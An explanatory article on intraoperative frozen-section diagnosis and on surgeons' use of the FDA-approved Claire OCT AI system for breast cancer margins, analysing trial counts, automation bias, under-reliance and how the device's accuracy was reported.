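# How surgeons and pathologists act on AI tissue diagnoses during operations

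## Tissue decisions during surgery and the consultation AI is compared with

An intraoperative tissue diagnosis is a finding about tissue that reaches the surgeon while the patient is still on the operating table. It normally comes from a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease by examining tissue, and the pathologist's opinion is called an intraoperative consultation. The usual method is the frozen section, in which laboratory staff freeze, slice and stain the tissue and the pathologist examines the slices under a microscope. The review *Advancements in Neurosurgical Intraoperative Histology* dates the technique to 1905, when the physician Louis B. Wilson hardened his samples in cold winter air.

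Developers have since built AI systems that classify tissue within minutes, and surgeons and pathologists have begun to use some of them alongside the frozen section. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Claire OCT System, made by the Toronto company Perimeter Medical Imaging AI. The device scans tissue from breast cancer operations by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses near-infrared light to show structure up to 2 mm below the surface, and its software marks areas suspicious for cancer. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026) lists two contraindications, using the system for diagnosis and using it to replace the standard laboratory examination.

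That examination, permanent histopathology, takes place after surgery and is the reference standard for both the frozen section and the AI. For a major organ resection, UC Davis Health's *Large Specimens, Including Cancer Resections* gives an expected time of three to four days, or longer if the case needs special stains. A surgeon deciding whether to continue cutting therefore has to rely on a faster, less complete method.

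### What surgeons ask, and what they do with the answer

Surgeons who consult a pathologist during an operation mostly want to know what a piece of tissue is, or whether any cancer remains at the edge of what they have removed. The largest survey of their reasons dates from 1992 and 1993, when pathologists at 472 hospitals, nearly all American, each picked 20 consecutive consultations and sent the surgeon a questionnaire about every case. Zarbo, Schmidt and colleagues analysed 9,164 of these consultations in *Indications and immediate patient outcomes of pathology intraoperative consultations*. In 51%, the surgeon wanted a diagnosis to decide the type or extent of the operation, and in 16%, to check the margins. Most of the remaining requests were about logistics, such as whether the sample held enough tissue for a later diagnosis, or what to tell the family.

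Surgeons modified, stopped or started a procedure in response to 39% of all consultations. The share was 47% for diagnostic consultations and 30% for margin checks. These figures come from surgeons' recollections at hospitals that volunteered, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The mix of questions also varies with the hospital. *Experience With the Use of Intraoperative Diagnosis* describes 228 cases from one cancer institute, where checking margins was the most common reason for a frozen section (46.9%), followed by primary diagnosis (32%) and the search for metastases (21.1%).

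During an operation to remove one lobe of the thyroid, the surgeon may send nearby lymph nodes for frozen section. If the pathologist finds a metastasis larger than 2 mm, the surgeon can remove the whole gland and clear the nodes on both sides of the neck in the same session, which spares the patient a second operation. Scerrino, Marcianò and colleagues (2026), in *Current Evidence, Selective Indications, and the Role of Lymph-Node Assessment*, consider this the most consistent use of frozen section in thyroid cancer. They see much less value in freezing the thyroid nodule itself when a needle biopsy has left the diagnosis uncertain. In one patient group they cite, frozen section changed the surgery appropriately in only 2.1% of cases and misdirected the surgeon more often.

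The surgeon has fewer options when checking a margin. The surgeon closes if the edge looks clear, and if it looks diseased can cut a shave, an extra slice from the wall of the cavity, though sometimes there is no tissue left to take. After a false alarm, the surgeon removes healthy tissue, which may spoil the shape of the breast. If a diseased margin is missed, the patient may need a re-excision, a second operation to remove what stayed behind.

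### From removal to the telephone call

The procedure begins with fresh tissue. Children's Mercy, an American children's hospital, asks surgeons on its test-catalogue page *Pathology* to send the specimen in a sterile cup without fixative and, if it is complex, to indicate the surgical margins clearly. Without that orientation, a pathologist who found cancer at an edge might be unable to tell the surgeon which wall of the wound to go back to.

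In the laboratory, a pathologist or an assistant first examines the specimen by eye and chooses which part to freeze. This step, called gross examination, limits what the pathologist can see under the microscope. If the specimen is small, they may not need to choose. In the mouth cancer study *Nodal frozen section + elective neck dissection*, staff froze lymph nodes under 5 mm whole and cut larger ones in half before freezing them.

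A technician then embeds the piece in a gel of glycols and resins and freezes it. (The gel is called "optimal cutting temperature compound", abbreviated OCT like the imaging method.) *A Comparative Analysis of Optimal Cutting Temperature (OCT) Compound and Water* explains that freezing turns the water inside the cells to ice, which makes soft tissue firm enough to slice. Fatty tissue has to be colder than watery tissue to be cut. Some laboratories freeze the block at about −20 °C inside the cryostat, the refrigerated cabinet that holds the blade, while others plunge it into isopentane at −78 °C. *Qualitative Comparison of Cryostat- versus Snap-Frozen Neurosurgical Intraoperative Consultations* (Priemer, Wysozan and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods on brain tumour biopsies because the way tissue freezes can affect slide quality.

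Next the technician cuts sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them. One current protocol, in *Rapid Automated Immunohistochemistry on Frozen Sections Enables Real‐Time Surgical Pathology Decisions*, uses 5-micrometre sections. The technician stains them for two minutes in hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, then dips them quickly twenty times in eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The pathologist reads the slide at once and telephones the surgeon. In the mouth cancer study, two pathologists read every slide, with four sections from each block, to lower the risk of missing a metastasis, and still finished in 20 minutes on average.

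Twenty minutes is also the usual standard, though hospitals may quote 20 to 30. Ireland's National Histopathology QI Programme, which collects quality figures from the country's laboratories, has a target of completing 85% of frozen sections within 20 minutes. In the programme's *12th National Data Report*, laboratories met that time in about 81% of 1,173 cases in 2024, counting every case equally. The busiest laboratory reached 93% and another only 41%. An AI system that returns a result in three minutes therefore saves the surgeon perhaps a quarter of an hour per sample, and more where the laboratory is slow or the surgeon sends several samples one after another.

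### How often the frozen section is wrong

Laboratories check each frozen section diagnosis against the permanent one and call the case discordant if the two differ. A case is deferred, rather than discordant, when the pathologist postpones the diagnosis until permanent histopathology.

In a College of American Pathologists monitoring programme, 174 laboratories reported their discordance and deferral rates every quarter. According to *The value of monitoring frozen section-permanent section correlation data over time* (2006), the mean rates were 1.36% for discordance and 2.35% for deferral. The medians were about half as high (0.70% and 1.20%), so a minority of laboratories with poor figures pulled the means up. Laboratories that stayed in the programme longer had lower rates of both. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Frozen Section Diagnosis Accuracy*, a review of 3,675 frozen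 section diagnoses across organ systems, found somewhat higher rates, with 2.7% discordant and 3.1% deferred. The most discordance was in specimens from the pancreas, lymph nodes and female reproductive organs.

Counted by case, about 1.4% of frozen sections in the Irish returns for 2024 were discordant and about 1.5% were deferred. The report's deferral rate of 6.7% for all sites is an average of the laboratories' rates, including a rate of 100% from a laboratory that handled only one frozen section that year and deferred it.

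Discordance and deferral rates need to be read together, because a pathologist who defers every difficult case will seldom be discordant, while one who never defers will sometimes guess. The National Histopathology QI Programme therefore says that a laboratory should defer more than 1% but no more than 5% of its frozen sections. The same trade-off applies to an AI system that may refuse to answer, so anyone comparing its accuracy with a pathologist's needs to know how many cases each left out.

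A discrepancy between the frozen section and the final diagnosis does not always harm the patient. In *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section*, Albright, Isaacson and Robinson (2026) reviewed 1,844 head and neck cases at the University of Iowa and found 71 discrepancies. They judged 48 of these (2.6% of all cases) to be major, meaning that the correct diagnosis would have changed the operation.

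In 14 of the 48 cases in their breakdown, the staff had frozen the wrong part of the specimen, usually from a long strip of mucosa where abnormal lining is hard or impossible to see with the naked eye. In 9 more, they had frozen the right piece but had not cut deep enough into it, so the cancer was still in the block and not on the slide. Two cases involved technical trouble, one of them a misunderstanding about the ink on a margin. In the remaining 23, the pathologist misread evidence that was on the slide. Software that reads slides perfectly could have helped with those 23 and with hardly any of the others. A device that scans the whole surface of a specimen, as OCT does, is aimed at the sampling problem but lacks the fine cellular detail of a stained slide.

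Pathologists misread frozen sections for several reasons. Ice distorts cells, and in thyroid tissue it can blur the nuclear features that pathologists use to recognise papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer. Pathologists also have little time and only a small sample. At Iowa, all the surgical pathologists take turns on the frozen section service, but otherwise each works in a subspecialty, so the doctor who reads a throat margin may spend most weeks on other organs. Nine of the 23 misreadings concerned dysplasia, an abnormal growth of the lining that can precede cancer, and pathologists grade it inconsistently even on permanent slides.

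### Why a pathologist defers

Even the best pathologist cannot answer some questions from a frozen section. Certain thyroid tumours count as cancer only if they have broken through their capsule. To rule that out, the pathologist must examine the entire capsule, which nobody can do in 20 minutes. Scerrino and colleagues conclude that pathologists cannot diagnose one such low-risk tumour from a frozen section. Other cases need immunohistochemistry, which uses antibody stains to identify cell types. In three of the Iowa misreadings, pathologists confused thyroid with parathyroid tissue, and telling them apart required these stains.

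Albright and colleagues advise pathologists to talk to the surgeon about deferral in thyroid cases of this kind. They also describe a partial answer, in which a pathologist who sees cancer but is unsure of the type reports "malignant cells present" and names the type later. This may be enough for the surgeon to act on. A surgeon who receives a deferral or a partial answer learns that the tissue at hand does not support a firmer decision, and can then choose the course that is easier to correct afterwards.

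### Positive margins and second operations

A margin is positive when cancer is at the edge of the removed tissue or closer to it than an agreed distance. Pathologists coat the outside of the specimen with ink and measure the distance from the ink to the nearest cancer cell. A lumpectomy is an operation that removes a breast tumour and keeps the breast. Its specimen has six margins, one for each face of a rough cube.

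The distance at which cancer makes a margin positive depends on the type of cancer. The trial behind the Claire approval followed guidelines from the Society of Surgical Oncology and the American Society for Radiation Oncology (SSO/ASTRO) and from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. As FDA describes the rule, invasive ductal carcinoma made a margin positive only if it touched the ink (0 mm), while ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, did so if it was within 2 mm. At 1 mm from the ink, DCIS would therefore make the margin positive but invasive carcinoma would not, so an imaging device that correctly detects invasive cancer 1 mm below the surface can still produce a "false" alarm.

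The reference standard also has a sampling problem. Pathologists examine selected slices of a lumpectomy specimen and, according to FDA, characterise less than 1% of the tissue volume, so a negative report means only that those slices were clear.

A positive margin does not always lead to a re-excision. Of the 206 women in the trial's main analysis, 28 still had at least one positive margin when surgery ended. Nineteen women (9.2% of the 206) later had a re-excision lumpectomy, and one had a mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast. Women with margins inside the limits who had no more surgery received other management, such as drugs or radiation. The 9.2% is a recent American figure but not a national average. The surgeons had trained on the device and were using it, the trial excluded women with lobular cancer, and follow-up ended within about three months. Some hospitals try to prevent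 re-excisions by running frozen sections on breast margins, although the fat makes the tissue harder to cut.

### What the software gives, and to whom

Some AI systems for the operating room name a diagnosis, such as a type of brain tumour. The diagnosis is usually based on a score between 0 and 1, which the system may show as a probability. This number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten diagnoses with a score of 0.9 are correct. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, argues that clinicians should see a calibrated confidence value, along with an alert when a sample differs too much from the model's training data.

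Other systems mark areas of an image without naming a diagnosis. Claire's software, ImgAssist, sorts regions of each OCT image into "suspicious" and "non-suspicious" and highlights the suspicious ones. The surgeon can switch the highlights on or off, or choose a "Show Less" setting that raises the threshold and so highlights fewer regions. These marks leave more work to the surgeon, who still has to look at the region, decide whether it is cancer and find the matching spot on the specimen. Pan also describes augmented-reality displays that project an estimated margin onto the surgeon's view of the patient. These add another risk, because a small alignment error puts the line in the wrong place.

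Finally, an AI system can abstain, meaning that it gives no diagnosis when its confidence is below a set threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how often this happens. A higher threshold yields fewer diagnoses, but they are normally more reliable.

A pathologist who receives the result can weigh it against the slide and the patient's scans, then telephone the surgeon with a single opinion. When the result goes straight to the surgeon, as with Claire, the surgeon must both interpret the image and decide what to do, though few surgeons learned to read this kind of image in training. The trial gave each surgeon classroom teaching and then between 5 and 10 supervised cases.

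### Counting right and wrong calls

Studies of these systems often use three measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased samples called diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy samples called healthy. Positive predictive value is the share of "diseased" calls that are correct. The counts below cover 1,330 breast margins from the Claire trial. They describe surgeons' decisions after seeing the images and marks, not the algorithm's performance alone.

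| Surgeon's decision with the device | Positive on pathology | Not positive on pathology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 16 | 105 | 121 |
| Clear | 49 | 1,160 | 1,209 |
| Total | 65 | 1,265 | 1,330 |

Sensitivity is 24.6% (16 of 65), and specificity is 91.7% (1,160 of 1,265). FDA reports specificity as 91.34% because it also counts five healthy margins that had no images. Positive predictive value is 13.2% (16 of 121), so about seven in eight suspicious calls were wrong by the pathologist's rule.

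The positive predictive value was this low despite a specificity above 90% because few margins contained disease. Only 65 of the 1,330 margins, about 5%, were positive, since the surgeons had already finished their standard operation and removed most of the cancer. With so many healthy margins, even a small error rate produced more false alarms than there were diseased margins. If 30% of the margins had been positive, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 56%. A developer who tests a system on a collection with many tumours will therefore report a higher positive predictive value than a surgeon will see at the end of an operation.

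### Following the output, ignoring it, and declining to answer

Deference means that a clinician follows the AI's output instead of their own judgement. This can turn out well, as when a surgeon sees nothing wrong in an image but cuts a shave because the software marked the area, and so removes cancer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong automated output, even when one's own correct judgement or other evidence contradicts it. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on the wrong output. For example, a surgeon might cut out tissue they had rightly thought healthy because the software highlighted it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software flagged nothing. For example, a surgeon might close the wound because the screen shows no marks, despite a firm spot on the specimen that would otherwise have prompted another slice. Errors of omission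 are harder to notice because nothing happens. Under-reliance is the opposite error of ignoring an automated output that is right.

Deferral means that the pathologist withholds a diagnosis until there is better evidence, while deference means letting the software decide. In an abstention, the software withholds a diagnosis, but the pathologist can still read the frozen section and telephone an answer to the surgeon. After a deferral, the surgeon usually has to finish the operation without a firm diagnosis.

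Counts alone cannot separate these behaviours. The 49 missed margins above could include cancer that the software marked and the surgeon dismissed, which is under-reliance, and cancer that the software did not mark, where the surgeon trusted the lack of a mark. Telling them apart requires knowing what the software displayed and what the clinician thought before looking at it. The Claire trial recorded part of this, because each surgeon had to declare the standard operation complete before seeing the OCT images, and then decided whether to cut more tissue with the images and marks in view.

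## Breast margins: what surgeons did with the marks of the Claire OCT system

In the Claire trial, surgeons called only 16 of 65 diseased margins suspicious, although the software could mark as many as 55 of them. They also dismissed hundreds of false marks. In seven of the 206 women in the main analysis, extra cutting removed every positive margin that the standard operation had left. The FDA reports these results in the summary it published with its approval of the system on 3 March 2026. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI's *Claire OCT System User Manual* (2026) contains the approved instructions and more counts.

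### How the marks reach the surgeon

Claire is a cart with a touchscreen. It is not sterile, so it stands at least 1.5 metres from the operating table. After the surgeon removes the lump, a trained user lays one side of it on a glass window, applies a vacuum to hold it flat and traces the scan area on a live camera image. The device then records a stack of cross-sections. A 4 by 4 cm side typically takes a minute, so all six sides can take several minutes.

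The threshold score for a mark is 0.75 in ImgAssist's ordinary display and 0.925 in "Show Less". A blue line appears above each marked region, and a button shows the number of marks. The button has a green outline when there are no marks, is red when the screen shows all marks, and is orange when the screen shows only the highest-scoring ones. Tapping the button opens a page of thumbnails, from which the surgeon can jump to the matching place in the scan.

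The software can leave suspicious tissue unmarked. It marks a region only if the suspicious pattern appears in several neighbouring cross-sections, and a quick scan with wide gaps between cross-sections may catch a small tumour in only one. Poor contact between the specimen and the glass can also spoil the output. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI warns users about both problems and tells them to confirm every mark in the underlying image.

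The company set the software to mark too much rather than too little. It describes a "human-AI team" in which the software screens for anything suspicious and the surgeon, as the "specificity engine", rejects the false marks. Surgeons who ignore most of the marks are therefore using the system as the company intended, as long as the marks they ignore are false.

Perimeter trained the current algorithm on tissue from 180 patients, according to the FDA. Targeted Oncology's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval to AI-Enabled System for Breast Cancer Margin Assessment* (2026) mentions a library of more than two million images. These figures are compatible, because a single scan can contain 300 cross-sections, but the number of patients is a better measure of how varied the training tissue was.

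### A standard operation first, then the device

The trial ran at 11 American sites between December 2021 and October 2024. It began with supervised training cases, followed by two randomised parts. Surgeons used a developmental version of the algorithm in Part A and the finished version in Part B. The FDA based its effectiveness analysis on Part B alone, and notes that Perimeter did not use the Part A results to tune the algorithm.

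The surgeon first removed the lump, checked it by the usual means, such as touch, specimen X-rays, ultrasound, a radiofrequency probe and intraoperative pathology, and cut any shaves that seemed necessary. The surgeon then declared the standard operation complete, and only then learned whether the patient was in the device arm or the control arm. Checks that would damage the specimen, such as intraoperative pathology, were an exception to this order because the device needs an intact surface to scan. Two patients went to the device arm for each one in the control arm.

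In the device arm, the surgeon next read the OCT images, with the marks available, and called each margin suspicious or clear. The surgeon could then cut up to two more shaves in any one direction and six in all. The pathologists who later examined the tissue did not know which arm the patient was in.

Because of this order, every later shave could be traced to the device. The order also discouraged surgeons from rushing the standard operation and leaving the rest to the device, though it may not have fully prevented this, since they knew that two patients in three would be checked again with it.

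The trial was randomised, but its main analysis compared each of the 206 women in the device arm with herself, before and after the surgeon used the device, instead of comparing the two arms. An explanation from the company's side, quoted in the investor newsletter BioTuesdays, likens this to measuring a patient's blood pressure before and after a pill. But drug trials usually include a placebo group, because blood pressure can fall for reasons other than the pill. In the Claire trial, surgeons removed extra tissue when they used the device, and extra shaves clear some margins without any device.

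### Seven women cleared, 76 women cut again

After the standard operation, 35 of the 206 women (17.0%) had at least one unaddressed positive margin, meaning one where the surgeon could still have removed tissue. After surgeons used the device, 28 women (13.6%) did, which is seven fewer, or a difference of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 6.88). The trial aimed to show that more than 1% of women would go from having such a margin to having none, and it did (p = 0.005).

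One per cent of 206 women is about two, and by the same test, clearing six women of positive margins would have been enough. The goal seems modest by a rough calculation. Surgeons cut 115 extra shaves. If they had spread these at random over the six sides of every woman's cavity, and each shave had cleared the margin it came from, about two women would have been cleared of positive margins. Surgeons using the device cleared about three times as many. The trial did not test how many women they would have cleared with 115 extra shaves guided only by touch and X-ray.

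The 115 shaves came from 76 women (36.9%). In 67 women (32.5%), at least one shave was a false positive, taken where pathologists found no positive margin. The total volume of these shaves averaged 2.8 cm³ per woman across all 206 women, or about 7.6 cm³ per woman who had any. Surgeons had already removed more healthy tissue than this without the device. During the standard operations, they cut 499 shaves, and 173 women had at least one false-positive shave.

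FDA concludes that the unnecessary shaves did not increase complications or make women less satisfied with their breasts. The evidence on satisfaction is weak, because questionnaire scores were similar across the groups but nobody formally tested the differences. FDA still later describes the effect as not statistically significant. The device may also have lengthened the operations, which averaged 87.7 minutes in the device arm, but FDA gives no figure for the control arm.

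In at least six women, a shave contained cancer although pathologists had found the margin next to it negative. The trial's rules still counted these shaves as false positives. FDA suggests that pathologists may have missed the cancer because they examine so little of each specimen.

The FDA counts these six women among 19 who benefited from the device. The others are the seven women cleared, four whose surgeons correctly detected cancer less than 1 mm from the edge, and two whose surgeons recognised the remaining cancer but did not remove it, one because there was no more tissue to take and the other because the surgeon had misunderstood the limit on shaves. It is hard to see what either of these last two women gained during the operation.

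Perimeter Medical Imaging AI also reports that 14 of the 115 device-guided shaves (12.2%) cleared a margin, compared with 34 of the 499 standard shaves (6.8%). This would be a good result, since the device-guided shaves came later, when there was less disease to find. But FDA's figures on positive margins per woman suggest a smaller gain. They add up to 56 positive margins before the device was used and 47 after, a net fall of nine. Nine cleared margins from 115 shaves would be a yield of 7.8%, only a little better than that of the standard shaves. The counts may differ because some margins needed two shaves or because a shave exposed new disease, but neither FDA nor the company reconciles them.

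### Second operations and the missing control figure

Neither FDA nor Perimeter Medical Imaging AI reports the control arm's re-excision rate, so the device arm's rate of 9.2% cannot show whether the device prevented second operations. According to BioTuesdays, the control rate was not reported because the company left the control data out of the final analysis and had added the control group only to reduce bias.

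The national average is a poor benchmark for the trial's 9.2% re-excision rate because rates vary widely between hospitals. Targeted Oncology puts the American average at about 20%, but in Moffitt Cancer Center's *Can AI Help Get Clearer Margins During Breast Surgery*, the breast surgeon Catherine Lee gives a range from 10% or less up to 50%. For surgeons who already had few repeat operations, 9.2% might be an ordinary result.

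The control group's re-excision rate would help, but it probably would not settle the matter. Part B enrolled 317 women, 208 of them in the device arm, leaving 109 controls. With groups of this size, the margin of error on a difference in re-excision rates would be about seven or eight percentage points either way, so only a large effect would have been distinguishable from chance.

The before-and-after result suggests that the device spared at most about one woman in 29 a second operation. This assumes that all seven women whose margins were cleared would otherwise have had one. The real figure is probably lower, since not every positive margin leads to a re-excision.

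Surgeons may also come to re-operate less often for narrow margins. In July, NRG Oncology (2026), a cancer research group, reported findings from a trial in postmenopausal women with hormone receptor-positive DCIS. Local recurrence was slightly more common with narrower margins, but margin width did not predict recurrence once the investigators accounted for other patient and tumour characteristics. They suggest that suitable patients may not need routine re-excision just because a margin is under 1 or 2 mm. This matters for Claire because its trial counted a margin as positive if DCIS was within 2 mm of the edge. FDA does not say how many of the seven cleared women had DCIS near the edge and how many had cancer at the ink, so the benefit to them is uncertain.

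### The software's marks and the surgeons' calls

FDA also reports how the software performs without a surgeon, and counts a margin as marked if it has at least one mark. The table compares those results with the surgeons' calls on the same 1,330 margins, of which 65 were diseased.

| Who or what made the call | Margins marked or called suspicious | Diseased margins among them | Positive predictive value | Diseased margins missed |
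|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, ordinary display (0.75) | 970 | 55 | 5.7% | 10 |
| AI alone, "Show Less" (0.925) | 388 | 28 | 7.2% | 37 |
| Surgeons with images and marks available | 121 | 16 | 13.2% | 49 |

At the lower threshold, the AI marked 73% of all margins, or nearly five per woman. A marked margin had a 5.7% chance of being diseased, only slightly higher than the 4.9% chance for a margin picked at random. Surgeons who followed every mark would have found most of the remaining cancer, but they would have cut again around almost the whole cavity and acted on 915 false alarms.

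The AI correctly marked 55 diseased margins, but the surgeons correctly called only 16 in total, so they did not act on at least 39 of the correct marks. That number could be as high as 49 if the surgeons found some of their 16 without the software's help. On its face, this is large-scale under-reliance on the AI.

The same scepticism spared much healthy tissue. Surgeons called 105 healthy margins suspicious, so they dismissed at least 810 of the AI's 915 false marks. They accepted at most 29% of the correct marks and at most 11% of the false ones, which raised the positive predictive value from 5.7% to 13.2%. A surgeon may reasonably act on a 13% chance of cancer, because a shave is a much smaller procedure than a second operation.

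The surgeons did better than chance at choosing among the marked margins. Of the 970 marked margins, 55 were diseased, so a random choice of 121 would have included about 7 diseased margins on average. The 121 that the surgeons chose included 16, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A random choice of 121 from the 388 margins marked at the higher threshold would have included about 9. The surgeons must have used information beyond the marks, either from reading the images themselves or from what they knew about the patient and the specimen.

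A tougher comparison would be with the 121 margins that the software scored highest, but FDA does not report it. A stricter software threshold might have done as well as the surgeons. If so, their review added less than the comparison with random selection suggests.

Surgeons recognised at least one diseased margin in 14 of the 35 women with cancer left at a margin that could be cut. In the other 21, they had the images but called every diseased margin clear.

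### Why the 39 ignored marks are uncertain

The investigators added the analysis of the software alone after the trial. It counts what the algorithm would have marked at each threshold, but FDA does not report which display setting the surgeons used. The figure of 39 assumes that they all used the ordinary setting. A surgeon who switched the display off would have had no marks to ignore. With "Show Less" on, the screen would have shown marks on only 28 diseased margins, and the surgeons would have passed over at least 12 of them.

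Even a visible mark on a diseased margin may have been in the wrong place. The AI marked 73% of all margins, so marking margins at random at that rate would have included about 47 of the 65 diseased ones. The AI marked 55, which is not much better. A surgeon could have examined a marked spot, correctly seen normal tissue there, and moved on while the cancer lay elsewhere on the same margin. This would be counted as a correct mark that the surgeon ignored. Identifying such cases would require matching each mark to the exact position of the cancer on the pathologist's slide.

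The limit on shaves may also have influenced the surgeons. They could take only two more in any one direction, and six in all, which gave them a reason to save shaves for the most worrying images. Surgeons in ordinary practice do not have this limit and might act on more marks, both correct and false.

The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. For the software alone at the lower threshold, FDA reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 25%, but the counts give 84.6% and 27.7%. At the higher threshold, it reports 44% and 70%, but the counts give 43.1% and 71.5%. The reported specificities match those for a larger set of 1,830 margins, which also includes margins where surgeons had already removed more tissue beyond the margin during the standard operation. These differences do not change the comparison much.

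The trial was too small to show whether surgeons judged margins more accurately in some patients than in others. They correctly identified every diseased margin in 7 of 20 affected women aged 65 or over, 2 of 13 aged 51 to 64, and 1 of 4 aged 50 or under. The FDA sees no clinically meaningful difference between the age groups. The investigators did not record breast density.

### The advertised accuracy of 88.1%

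News reports of the approval emphasized a different number, 88.1%, which is the share of margins that surgeons using the device called correctly (16 diseased and 1,160 healthy, or 1,176 out of 1,335). CancerNetwork's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval to AI Device for Breast Cancer Surgery* (2026) and Targeted Oncology both present it as the accuracy of the system itself.

High accuracy can be misleading here because almost all of the margins were healthy, and accuracy counts a needless shave and a missed cancer as equal errors. A surgeon who called every margin clear without looking at the screen would have been right about 1,270 of the 1,335 (95.1%) but would have left all the remaining cancer in place.

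Targeted Oncology also reports that the trial showed a significant reduction compared with the standard-care arm. But the p-value it quotes, 0.005, comes from the test against the 1% goal, which involved no control patients. CancerNetwork reports that 26 patients benefited, seven more than the FDA counts.

In the conclusions of its summary, FDA gives the sensitivity of "device-aided clinical decisions" as 61.5%, which readers can easily mistake for the surgeons' sensitivity with the device, which was 24.6%. The higher figure comes from a post hoc analysis that also counts the cancer surgeons had already found during the standard operation. In that analysis, the standard checks alone found 57 of 117 diseased margins (48.7%), and adding the device raised the number to 72 (61.5%). False alarms rose from 451 to 549, so specificity fell from 72.1% to 65.8%.

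Any second check used this way will raise sensitivity, because it can only add to the margins already called suspicious. With the device, the surgeons found 15 more diseased margins but also raised 98 more false alarms. Choosing the same number of extra margins at random would have found five or six diseased ones.

### Ruling cancer in but not out

Under the label, surgeons can use Claire to find cancer that other checks have missed, but not to dismiss a suspicion they already have because the image looks clean. The FDA describes this as using the device to "rule in" disease and not to "rule out" positive findings from the standard checks.

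The trial's results support this restriction. Of the margins that surgeons called clear, 4.1% were diseased, against 4.9% of all margins, so these were only slightly safer than average. Disease was somewhat less common in margins with no marks at the lower threshold (10 of 360, or 2.8%), but few margins were free of marks at that setting. The less cluttered "Show Less" display left more margins unmarked, but a blank image was less reliable, since 37 of the 942 unmarked margins (3.9%) were diseased.

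In the trial, surgeons used the device after finishing the standard shaves, so an image without marks could not lead them to skip one. FDA notes that in ordinary practice, surgeons may use the device during the standard checks instead. A surgeon could then make an error of omission, skipping a planned shave because the image has no marks and so leaving cancer behind.

The potential loss is large compared with the benefit measured in the trial. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI counted 54 women with a positive margin after the surgeon removed the main lump, and 35 after the standard shaves. The shaves cleared the margins of 19 women, while the device cleared those of seven. If clean images led surgeons to skip the shaves that had cleared seven of those 19 women, the device would have no net benefit.

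Earlier use could also help, because surgeons would see the images while there was more disease to find and might avoid some of the needless shaves that 84% of the women had during the standard operation. The trial cannot show which effect would be larger. The FDA calls the danger of overruling a suspicious finding theoretical and relies on training and labelling to reduce it. Nobody has tested whether these measures work, because the trial's design made this mistake impossible.

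The labelling also excludes women whose main diagnosis is lobular carcinoma, as the trial did. Publicity can obscure this restriction. Be Giant's *For breast cancer patients, the agonizing wait for a post-surgery ‘all clear’*, a magazine feature from August 2026, opens with a woman who had positive margins after two operations and then chose a double mastectomy. She had invasive lobular carcinoma, so the current label would not have covered her.

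### Permitted updates and use since approval

Perimeter may change the algorithm without a new application to FDA if it follows a plan that FDA approved with the device. The plan lets the company retrain the model on new clinical data, vary the training images within set bounds and move to a more efficient design. Before releasing an update, the company must test it on part of a locked set of images with known pathology. The new version must be no worse than the approved one in sensitivity, specificity and overall ability to separate diseased from healthy tissue, and its pattern of marks must stay stable.

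In its approval letter, FDA (2026) requires the company to list changes made under the plan in an annual report, and a change outside the plan that could affect safety or effectiveness would generally need a new submission. CancerNetwork therefore goes too far in describing the plan as allowing improvements without FDA oversight.

The required tests measure the algorithm, not the surgeon using it. In the trial, the software alone found 55 diseased margins at the lower threshold, and the surgeons acted correctly on at most 16. An update could help the software find more diseased margins without changing how many the surgeons act on correctly. That number could even fall if surgeons who had learned to discount the old version's frequent false marks kept discounting the new version's better ones.

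The approval letter also requires the company to report how many devices it sells, and any deaths, serious injuries or dangerous malfunctions linked to them. It names no specific post-approval study of re-excisions. A needless shave or a missed margin might never appear in these reports, since both are common in lumpectomies done without the device.

In March 2026 the company planned to begin a nationwide launch within weeks, according to Targeted Oncology. As of early October, there appear to be no published figures from routine use on second operations or on how often surgeons follow the marks.

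## Repeat breast surgery after human checks, routine shaves and earlier devices

Claire's re-excision rate of 9.2% has no control figure for comparison, but some older ways of avoiding a second breast operation do. The largest fall in a randomised trial came from shaving the whole wall of the cavity, with no image or reading to guide the surgeon. With the shaves, 10% of women needed a second operation, against 21% without them. The rate was 19.8% with MarginProbe, a handheld electrical probe, and 25.8% without it. Lumicell's fluorescence system may have spared 8 of 357 women a second operation, but its trial had no control group large enough to check this. Some hospitals that freeze every margin report reoperation rates of 1.5% to 2.5%, also without controls.

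MarginProbe turns an electrical measurement into a positive or negative reading. Lumicell's software highlights tissue where a dye glows more brightly than a threshold set for that patient. Both results are automated, but unlike Claire's software, neither device uses deep learning to read images.

### Freezing every margin

In a breast frozen section programme, pathologists freeze tissue from all sides of the lump while the patient is still under anaesthetic, and the surgeon removes more tissue wherever they find cancer. The meta-analysis *Accuracy of frozen section in intraoperative margin assessment for breast-conserving surgery* pooled 4,293 examinations and found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 97%, although results varied widely between studies.

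Hospitals that check margins by frozen section during surgery report few second operations. Tan, Sitoh and Sim (2014), in *The Value of Intraoperative Frozen Section Analysis for Margin Status*, describe 161 patients at a private clinic in Singapore, where pathologists froze six margins from each specimen. Four patients (2.5%) had a reoperation, one of them because the frozen section had missed cancer in a lymph node. *Intraoperative Frozen Section Analysis for Margin Status in Breast Conserving Therapy* reports a reoperation rate of 1.5% at a hospital in north-east India and cites an Egyptian series with 3 reoperations among 219 patients.

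These rates leave out women who lose the breast during the first operation, since they cannot need a re-excision later. The review *Margin Matters* describes a practice in which surgeons perform a mastectomy after two or more failed margins in a row. In Singapore, breast conservation succeeded in 138 of the 161 patients.

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota also routinely freezes lumpectomy margins. Boughey and colleagues found a lower reoperation rate there than in national data. But this comparison can't separate the effect of frozen section from that of other differences between one specialist hospital and a whole country, such as the surgeons' experience and how much tissue they remove at the first cut.

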